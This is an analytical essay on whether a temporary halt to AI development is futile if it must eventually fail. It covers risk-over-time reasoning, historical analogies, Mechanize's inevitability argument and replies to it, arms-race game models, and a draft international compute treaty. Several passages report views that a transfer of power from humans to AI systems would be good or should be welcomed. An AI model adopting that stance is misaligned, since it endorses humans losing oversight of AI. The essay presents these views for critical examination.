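# Whether restraint on AI is pointless if it must eventually fail

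## The argument that a halt which cannot last is futile

The futility argument is that restraint on artificial intelligence achieves nothing if it must eventually fail. People raise it against most proposals to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. On this view, chips get cheaper, methods improve, and companies and countries compete, so somebody will eventually build whatever the restraint kept back, and a halt of five or ten years does little more than delay it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, hold a strong form of this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable".

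Many supporters of restraint accept much of this forecast but disagree with critics about what a temporary halt is worth. In 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that most of them expected any pause to be temporary. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues for stopping dangerous AI soon but thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long.

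### What restraint is, and why it wears out

Restraint is any deliberate limit on building or releasing more capable AI. A halt is a form of restraint that stops all capability advances for a time, while pacing only slows them. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as setting the speed of development according to how well security and institutions are keeping up.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, describes two ways a single company can restrain itself. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means slowing down and using the months of its advantage to work on safety. A company can also drop out of the race and let others pass. Neither does much about the companies that carry on, so Carlsmith focuses mostly on collective restraint, through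 national regulation or international agreement.

Proposals also differ in when the restraint starts and what ends it. In the 2023 debate, a "simple pause" meant a halt of fixed length, such as the six months requested in an open letter that year. In a "surgical pause", developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous and resume before rivals catch up. A "regulatory pause" would last until an agency could test and license new models. A "total stop" would have no planned end.

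A halt is usually meant to gain time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. People worry most about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system had the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

Most proposals rely on controlling compute, meaning the calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it. Advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers and sit in large, power-hungry data centres, so governments can find and count them. Two trends weaken this control. Chips deliver more calculation per dollar every year, and algorithmic progress produces methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic progress is harder to police because it needs less conspicuous equipment. Carlsmith cites a 2024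 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a training run that needs a thousand chips today would need about 125 in two years.

A limit on large collections of chips therefore becomes less effective over time. In the extreme case, Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten, people could one day train advanced AI on a laptop, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. He also tried severely restricting the world's compute in a forecasting tool that had predicted transformative AI for 2040, and the latest date he could get was 2070.

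### The premises

Written out, the futility argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Any restraint on AI will fail some day.
2. If restraint fails, the outcome is the same as if nobody had tried it.
3. Therefore restraint on AI achieves nothing.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most of the public argument concerns the first, and the falling cost of AI gives it real support. That premise differs from the claim that a halt could never begin. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes and disagrees with a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's two objections are that nobody can bring about a halt and that a halt would be bad. Neither is the claim that a halt would change nothing if governments achieved it and later lost it.

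That last claim is the second premise, and the argument depends mainly on it. People seldom state it. Alexander came close when he wrote of the six-month proposal that the pause would end "and then we're more or less where we are right now". His reason was specific to that proposal, since most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. For a halt of several years, the premise needs its own defence, because "AI will be built" leaves open when it is built, whether it comes in tested steps or one leap, whether the builder is a company under inspection or a secret military project, and whether the world by then has regulators who understand the technology. Carlsmith warns against picturing restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unaltered. He would apply restraint again at each new level of capability and adjust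 the standards if unapproved projects were catching up.

The second premise leaves out how much a temporary halt can reduce risk. Suppose the first premise is true and somebody will certainly build superintelligence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if they build it now and 20% if they build it five years later, because alignment research will have advanced. If governments agreed on a halt and it collapsed after five years, it would still have cut the risk by ten percentage points, a third of the total. If it collapsed after one year, and the risk fell evenly over time, it would have cut the risk by two points.

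Let R(t) be the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives t years from now. A halt of T years lowers the risk by R(0) − R(T). The futility argument requires that difference to be zero for every length of halt that anyone could achieve, meaning that the risk doesn't change with time. If the risk falls by enough to outweigh the harm done by waiting, a halt is worth having even though it ends in failure. A halt does more harm than good if the risk rises, or falls by too little to outweigh that harm. It is useless only in the narrow case where delay brings neither a net gain nor a net loss. Someone who thinks that the risk is constant and that waiting is very harmful should therefore call a halt harmful rather than futile.

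Carlsmith notes that the value of a delay depends roughly on how fast the risk falls, even if the risk starts at 99%. He roughly estimates that 0.75% of people die each year, many of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and that the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, is 0.1%. On these figures, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. In the example, the risk falls by two points a year. Even after subtracting deaths at 0.75% a year, an average person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence rises from 70% to about 77%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's formal model of this trade-off supports only fairly short delays for people now alive.

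Nobody has measured R(t), and the 30% and 20% figures are invented. Carlsmith thinks a fall of the required size would be "quite easy to achieve" for some years, though perhaps not for decades. This is a judgement about how research would go, and critics of restraint disagree with it.

### Why the risk might stay flat, or rise

A halt could stall much of alignment research, because researchers may need more advanced models to experiment on. Nora Belrose argued along these lines in the 2023 debate, saying that alignment theory written before interesting AI systems existed had led the field into dead ends. But the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

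A halt of only a few years could also achieve little because the problem is so hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour an international ban, doubt that people of present intelligence can solve alignment at all, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancement to take more than a decade. If all of them are right, a three-year halt would help very little, and one long enough to matter would have to stay in force through many rounds of cheaper chips and better methods. Lifland also thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that the United States should halt soon and try to negotiate a longer slowdown with China.

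A halt raises the risk only if it leaves the world worse placed than before. The best-known way this could happen is through an overhang, in which chips and methods pile up unused during the halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Developers stop their largest training runs, but chip makers go on improving their products, so when the halt ends, every company trains at once on much more powerful hardware. Engineers then face a system far beyond anything they have tested, whereas without the halt they would have met a series of slightly stronger systems and could have found the faults in the weaker ones first. If that jump raised the risk of the year-five launch to 35%, the halt in the example would have added five percentage points of risk. Pacing should create a smaller overhang, because developers keep using the new chips.

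A halt can also change who develops advanced AI first. If American companies stop and Chinese companies do not, the Americans later resume where they stopped, with a smaller lead. Within any one country, the most cautious companies are the most likely to comply. Leicht, who takes pacing seriously, considers it a "blunder" to halt and then resume in a worse position. Carlsmith shares the concern about authoritarian states, but he worries even more that enforcing a halt worldwide could concentrate power in whoever enforces it.

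Some opponents fear that a halt might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a pause would break the momentum of investment and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, after which superintelligence might never come. Barnett (2023), who co-wrote the Mechanize essay two years later, saw a considerable chance in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that society would in practice impose an indefinite ban. These worries are serious for anyone who expects great benefits from AI, but they contradict the first premise. A halt cannot be both pointless because it is bound to fail and dangerous because it will never end. Grace replies to the fear of a permanent halt that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

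### Two ancestors of the argument

The reasoning is much older than AI. The Stoics held that fate determines everything, and their critics responded with the lazy argument, also called the idle argument. Cicero presents it in *De Fato*, written in 44 BC, as advice to a sick man. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that the same reasoning would do away with all action in life. Bailly points out in *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, his university lecture notes on Stoicism, that it can be applied to just about any future event.

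The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered by dividing events into two classes. Some are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Others depend on other events. Laius cannot be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus argued that recovery from an illness belongs to the second class, because the doctor's visit may be fated just as the cure is.

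The second premise of the futility argument treats the outcome of AI as a simple event, one that will happen whatever anyone does, like the death of Socrates. This is harder to justify than it was in the ancient lazy argument, which began from a settled outcome, the patient's recovery or death. The forecast about AI settles only that somebody will build it, much as one might know that a patient will have an operation but not who will perform it or how. Cicero adds that the philosopher Carneades rejected Chrysippus's reply and attacked the belief in universal fate instead. That dispute matters little for AI, because the forecast rests on costs and competition rather than fate.

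Modern discussion of this kind of argument goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who classified the arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. His *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) previewed the three theses of his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. The perversity thesis is that a reform brings about the opposite of its aim. The jeopardy thesis is that a reform is not worth making because it endangers some earlier achievement. The futility thesis is that attempts at change "will simply fail to 'make a dent'" (1991, quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*).

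Hirschman observed that it is difficult to argue both that a change will backfire and that it will have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. In the AI debate they often appear together. In Alexander's summary of the case against a six-month pause, the pause is "useless" and, a few lines later, worse than useless because of the overhang. A critic may offer the second claim as a fallback, but support for one counts against the other, because an overhang can build up only if the halt holds developers back.

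Hirschman's futility thesis does not fit AI as neatly as its name suggests. He had in mind reformers who try to change a society and find that its deep structure stays the same. In the argument about AI, the change is coming anyway, and the people trying to hold it back are the ones whose efforts supposedly have no effect. That is closer to what Hirschman, looking back on his book in The American Prospect, called the progressive counterpart of the futility thesis, the claim that people should adopt a policy because it is the "tide" of history. The computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly argues that AI succession, in which AI systems replace humans as the most powerful agents on Earth, is inevitable and that people should welcome it. Hirschman advised reformers to give up such claims, which he thought appealed to anxiety and fear instead of reason and judgement. He also told them to take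 the standard objections to their own proposals seriously, because opponents are good at spotting the real dangers.

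## Mechanize's 2025 essay arguing that the future of AI is already decided

Barnett and colleagues published *The future of AI is already written* on Mechanize's website on 6 October 2025. Their company develops simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, according to its founding announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. The essay is about jobs and does not discuss superintelligence or the danger of people losing control of AI. But it defends at length the first premise of the futility argument, that any restraint on AI will eventually fail, and its reasoning would apply to any technology that gives its owners a large advantage.

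### From the tech tree to full automation

Barnett and colleagues start from what they call the tech tree, in which each technology depends on earlier ones. People couldn't build telescopes until they had learned to grind lenses, for example. They argue that an invention follows quickly once its preconditions exist. They estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

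They support this with two historical patterns. Inventors working independently often create the same device at about the same time. Societies with no contact also come to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, much as Spain did. The three founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people find whatever their culture.

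Finally, the founders argue that a country that refuses a technology with quick and overwhelming economic or military benefits falls behind the countries that adopt it, so attempts to prevent such a technology fail. They think AI's benefits are this large because it could in principle do any task. They also expect fully autonomous systems to beat tools that assist workers. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers.

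The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He admitted that a convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Since nobody can do that, the argument depends heavily on how strong the historical examples are.

### How close together the inventions came

The independent inventions that the essay cites happened very close together. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The longest of these gaps is under a year, which is very short compared with a halt of five or ten years.

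Three pairs are too few to show how common such pairs are. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for rival inventors of each. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. He counted generously, including the transistor because a physicist patented a similar idea in 1926, though that physicist probably never built one. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes a stronger claim, that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

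In ordinary research, by contrast, independent discovery is rare. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate and settles on about 2 to 3% for typical scientific papers. If an abandoned idea has that chance each year of occurring to someone else, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Independent discovery has also become rare among patents. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies "interferences", cases in which the US Patent Office found two applicants claiming the same invention. These made up as many as one in twenty patents in the nineteenth century, but the rate has since fallen by more than 98% because inventors increasingly work on different things.

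These low rates barely weaken the essay's claim about AI. Clancy points out that ideas attract many competitors when people can see in advance that they will matter. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% each year, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12%. Few ideas have drawn as many competitors as advanced AI, so if one company gave it up, another would very probably build it soon after.

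But a short gap between inventors shows only how long the world waits when one of them drops out and the others carry on. This is good evidence against restraint by a single company, but poor evidence about restraint that covers everybody. Hall and Héroult were both free to experiment, so their finishing in the same year doesn't show how long a rule binding both of them would have delayed aluminium.

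The order of arrival can matter even when the gap is short. The world was going to have telephones either way, but the few hours between Bell's and Gray's filings at the patent office helped to decide who would own them. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's telephone, fought Bell's company in a dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

### What separated societies had in common

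The essay lists the wheel among the technologies that distant civilizations developed independently. Drago (2025), co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs knew of the wheel but used it only on children's toys. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees because people can push carts themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but had them carry cargo on their backs. Whatever the reason, the Aztecs used the wheel very differently from other societies that developed it.

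Wars that cut scientists off from each other offer a more recent test. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%. Each year, the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike. Soviet and American mathematics also drifted apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such questions. Clancy concludes that if human knowledge had to develop again, the main body would probably turn out much the same, but the more specialized parts would not.

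Advanced AI surely belongs to the trunk, but it is less clear that alignment does. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make systems more capable and a weaker one to solve safety problems that may appear only in much stronger systems, so advanced AI and alignment could arrive years apart. Drago makes the same point about computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defence tools.

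*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong reply to Mechanize, agrees with the essay about convergence but does not accept its conclusion. The post accepts that full automation is inevitable and treats long delays as accidents of history. For example, Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries. But the post maintains that people still choose where a technology is deployed, how fast, and for whose benefit.

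### Technologies that people did slow down

Three years before the Mechanize essay, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued against the idea that economic forces make technologies unstoppable. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organized a moratorium on some early recombinant DNA experiments. Many countries have avoided altering human embryos without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it.

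Economic forces can be weak even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace notes that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Barnett and colleagues respond to most of this. They argue that countries could do without nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. Cloning, they say, would take decades or even centuries to give a country an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them. They also cite several controls that failed, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century and American restrictions on strong encryption in the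 1990s.

The answer is fairly good. A strep vaccine would save many lives, but no country would gain power over its rivals by having it first, and AI might well give a country that power. Drago objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if people develop a technology, its advantage is taken to have been decisive, and if they don't, its advantage is taken to have been too small. This is a fair complaint about how the essay handles history, but it matters less for AI, because the advantages are visible beforehand and the theory makes a definite prediction. Grace disputes the advantages themselves. She argues that if AI is likely to kill the people who build it, building it is no more attractive than eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty. Her reply depends on the builders believing in the danger, and many may not.

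The case for a temporary halt, though, depends more on how long these delays lasted than on how they ended. The ban on strep vaccine trials lasted about three decades. Even the American encryption controls, which the founders cite as a failure, took up to five years to collapse, about as long as the halt in the earlier example. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI have a bad mental habit of treating any force as either nothing or unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time".

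### The case for hurrying

Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating" the use of a transformative technology "may be possible", and write that only giving it up altogether seems beyond human power. They also want to speed automation up, which would be pointless if nobody could change when it arrives. If people can hasten it, they can presumably delay it too. The essay therefore supports the first premise of the futility argument but not the second, that a failed restraint changes nothing. To reject a halt, Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument that waiting does harm.

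They devote about 175 of the essay's roughly 1,950 words to that argument. They predict great wealth, cures that could extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain, and richer experiences than people can have now. They say these benefits will likely far outweigh the drawbacks, but don't estimate either. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, describes the passage as a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence.

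Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead. Drago thinks this relies too much on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines. He argues that many governments that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens because they do not need the citizens' work.

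Barnett gave a fuller defence in the comments on a LessWrong post by Kulveit, an AI researcher who had criticized the essay. He said that faster progress could save billions of lives through medicine. He thought AI systems were unlikely to seize power violently, and he did not think a pause would meaningfully reduce that risk. Even if it would, he considered the risk low enough to accept. He also said that a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems would probably be good, or at least neutral.

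Barnett's belief that a pause would barely change the risk is the missing second premise. In the notation used earlier, he thinks that R(t) is low and almost flat and that many people would die because of the delay, which would make a halt harmful rather than futile. But he gave no reason in that reply to think that extra years of research and preparation would achieve so little.

### Whether people can steer

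Drago named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He agrees that each technology depends on earlier ones, but he thinks people can choose which of the available technologies to develop first. His main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels were cheaper for a long time, but governments and investors funded wind and solar power anyway. Costs fell as production grew, and renewables can now compete on price. Drago wants the same early support for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

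The comparison is imperfect because solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, so a buyer loses little by switching, while an AI assistant that needs a human to work with it may always cost more than a system that does not. Mechanize predicts that it will in the long run. Drago replies that assistive tools are more useful today and have more potential customers, so they could improve faster. He admits he cannot guarantee success and thinks the work has to start before automation leaves ordinary people with less money to spend.

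Kulveit objects that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate collective action and thinks an "intentional civilization" could choose its own way through the tech tree. One commenter called the trend wishful thinking and added that such a change would take 100 to 500 years, while the problems from AI will arrive in 10 to 50. If those dates are right, Kulveit's hope cannot justify a short halt. If institutions improve faster, waiting has a benefit apart from alignment research, because a more capable society would be making the decisions when the halt ends.

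Keller accepts far more of the essay's outlook and calls it "obviously correct" that technology shapes society. Keller cites research finding that rice, which needs shared irrigation, and wheat, which suits family farms, produce different cultures. This view of technology is also why Keller worries about AI, since governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour have less reason to treat them well.

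Keller argues that even if an outcome is inevitable, it still matters how it comes about. Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever, but Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A commenter on Kulveit's post made the same point by saying that passengers in a car travelling at 60 miles an hour care whether it stops by braking or by hitting a wall.

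These examples are direct evidence against the second premise, but they don't show that a slower route is better. The United States won its independence quickly and became, as Keller says, the most powerful country on Earth. Keller does not want America to stop AI progress on its own, and takes seriously the children who will die if medical and safety technology comes later. Keller thinks Barnett and colleagues should argue openly that speed is worth the added risk, instead of presenting themselves as carried along by forces they can't control.

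### How a belief in inevitability can come true

Predicting that somebody will build dangerous AI can make it more likely, because companies, governments and engineers all act partly on what they expect others to do.

This can happen through recruitment. Drago argues that AI development depends on a small number of very skilled people, and reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. Someone who believes that others will do the work anyway has less reason to refuse a job. The Mechanize essay ends with the question "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and an announcement that the company is hiring software engineers. Every engineer who joins because they think the outcome is inevitable brings it closer. Drago likens this to Karl Marx calling revolution a law of history and still writing a pamphlet urging people to start one. The comparison is a little unfair, since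 people can consistently try to hasten something they think is certain.

The same thing can happen between rival companies or countries. Grace illustrates it with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back, and building costs 1 unit. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10. If there is no catastrophe and only one side has built, it takes 10 from the other. The numbers are invented, and they give these average results:

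| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −1 |
| A builds | A: −1, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A side that builds alone loses 1 and then has equal chances of gaining or losing 10, so it averages −1. If both sides hold back, each gets 0, so holding back is better when the other side does too. If the other side builds, holding back yields −10 and building yields −6, so building is better. Both sides would be best off holding back, but each will do so only if it trusts the other to do the same.

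Let p be the probability that A assigns to B building. A's expected payoff is −10p if it holds back and −1 − 5p if it builds, so A should build once p is above 20%. Suppose each side starts at 10%. Both hold back and lose nothing. Then an essay convinces both that the technology is inevitable, and each raises its estimate to 50%. Holding back now looks worth −5 and building −3.5, so both build and end up at −6. People will probably cite the forecast as having been right all along, although it came true only because it changed what each side believed.

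A determinist can reply that the real situation is an ordinary arms race, in which building is the better choice whatever the other side does. With Grace's stakes, this is true if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, while above 90% building is never the better choice. Only between those figures does the outcome depend on what each side expects the other to do, and the 20 to 30% risk in the earlier example is below that range.

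However, these stakes make a catastrophe no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times worse, a loss of 100 for each side, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe passes about 8%. With those stakes and a 50% chance of catastrophe, a side should build only if it is more than 92% sure that the other will. How much damage a belief in inevitability can do therefore depends heavily on how much worse leaders think extinction would be than defeat.

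Grace also tried a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one case she set the chance that unaligned AI would cause doom at only 7% and had the rival put everything into speed. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. She thinks her models are probably not very good, but better than the intuition that racing always makes sense when a rival is racing.

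## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence and how long such a halt could last

Most of the inventors in Mechanize's examples could continue if a rival stopped, but a treaty could bind all competitors at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares. They do not expect governments to sign the treaty soon and offer it as something to build towards. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

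### What the draft would forbid

The central rule limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Countries would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because people around the world have copies of many of them.

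The draft treaty's main limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is below what companies were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted to leave room for methods that get more capability from the same compute.

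To enforce the limit, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and put it under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Owners could keep using their chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables. If they still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

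The draft also bans research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but think that better methods alone would otherwise keep raising capabilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical.

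The United States and China would run the agreement, each with a veto. Together they could order an inspection of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but either could block an inspection of its own territory, so each would rely heavily on its own spies and satellites. Members could respond to a country that pursued superintelligence anyway with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres.

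### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

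The treaty's drafters leave the conditions for lifting the ban open to debate. Their suggestions include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the halt might fail before then. A government could run a secret project, or a country outside the agreement could build superintelligence. Leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret superintelligence against the danger of cancelling the treaty and building one themselves. Even so, Scher and colleagues think that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They expect much less from narrower halts. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch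 up in around six months, and if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### How fast a fixed limit wears out

Suppose that when the treaty starts, a dangerous system needs k times the permitted compute, and that better methods divide this requirement by g every year. After t years the system needs k/gᵗ times the permitted amount. The limit stops working when gᵗ equals k, so it holds for

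T = ln(k) / ln(g) years.

If a dangerous system needs 1,000 times the limit, or 10^27 FLOP, the limit holds for 3 years when methods improve tenfold a year. It holds for 6.3 years at threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, and for 17 years if limits on research cut the rate to 1.5 times a year. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, puts the largest training runs up to 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. At threefold a year, each factor of ten in the compute needed adds or removes only about 2.1 years.

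The rate of improvement matters more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects some of the estimates. The 2024 study that Carlsmith cites covered 231 language models and implies improvement by a factor of 2.7 a year. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a factor of about 2.5 in 2022, before they helped found Mechanize. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of 179 models on a single scale and found somewhat faster gains than earlier work had. Peter Barnett, who co-authored the draft treaty and is not the Barnett of Mechanize, gives the widest range in *The Closing Window* (2026).

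| Estimate | Yearly improvement (g) | How long a 1,000-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Research limits work (assumed) | 1.5 | 17 years |
| Image recognition, 2022 | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| Language models, 2024, central estimate | 2.7 | 7 years |
| Language models, 2024, 95% range | 1.8 to 6.4 | 12 to 3.7 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 10 to 3.9 years |
| Peter Barnett | 3 to 60 | 6.3 to 1.7 years |

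These rates come from years in which companies were spending more and more on compute, and a halt would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. On this account, methods seemed to improve every year largely because training runs were growing about fourfold a year. A treaty that kept runs small would then slow the improvement even if nobody policed researchers. The evidence is partly extrapolated, but it gives some reason to expect a rate below 2.7 during a halt. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post from June 2026, proposes capping the compute that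 companies use for research, which would slow progress through the same dependence on compute.

But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If research limits held the rate of progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, one discovery of that size would take almost five years off the 17. AI systems could also speed up the research themselves, though in August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that existing models could do much of this. By the end of November 2026, Amodei had written, in the post that Lifland answers, that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

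The draft lets officials lower the limit as methods improve, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. By their figures for the speed of an H100, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, some 31 times the legal limit. A system that needs 10^27 FLOP at the start of the halt would be within that cluster's reach after about 3.5 years at the historical rate of improvement, or 8.5 years at a rate of 1.5, so hiding 1,000 chips would cut the life of the halt in half.

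### Cheaper to use and cheaper to train

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. With g = 13, the treaty's limit would last only 2.7 years. But Epoch AI measured the cost of using a model, and the treaty's limit applies to training.

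The costs of training and using a given level of AI capability can fall at very different speeds. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which lowers the price of using that level of capability without making the large model any cheaper to create. Competition also lowers prices. Estimates also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. For models that anyone can download, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes a fall of about 3-fold a year to better methods and 1.3-fold to cheaper chips. The figure for methods is close to the estimates for training.

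Cheaper chips make cheating on the treaty more affordable, though they do not loosen its limits, which are set in calculations rather than dollars. If computing power per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $36,000 in ten years. The ban on designing better chips is meant to prevent this.

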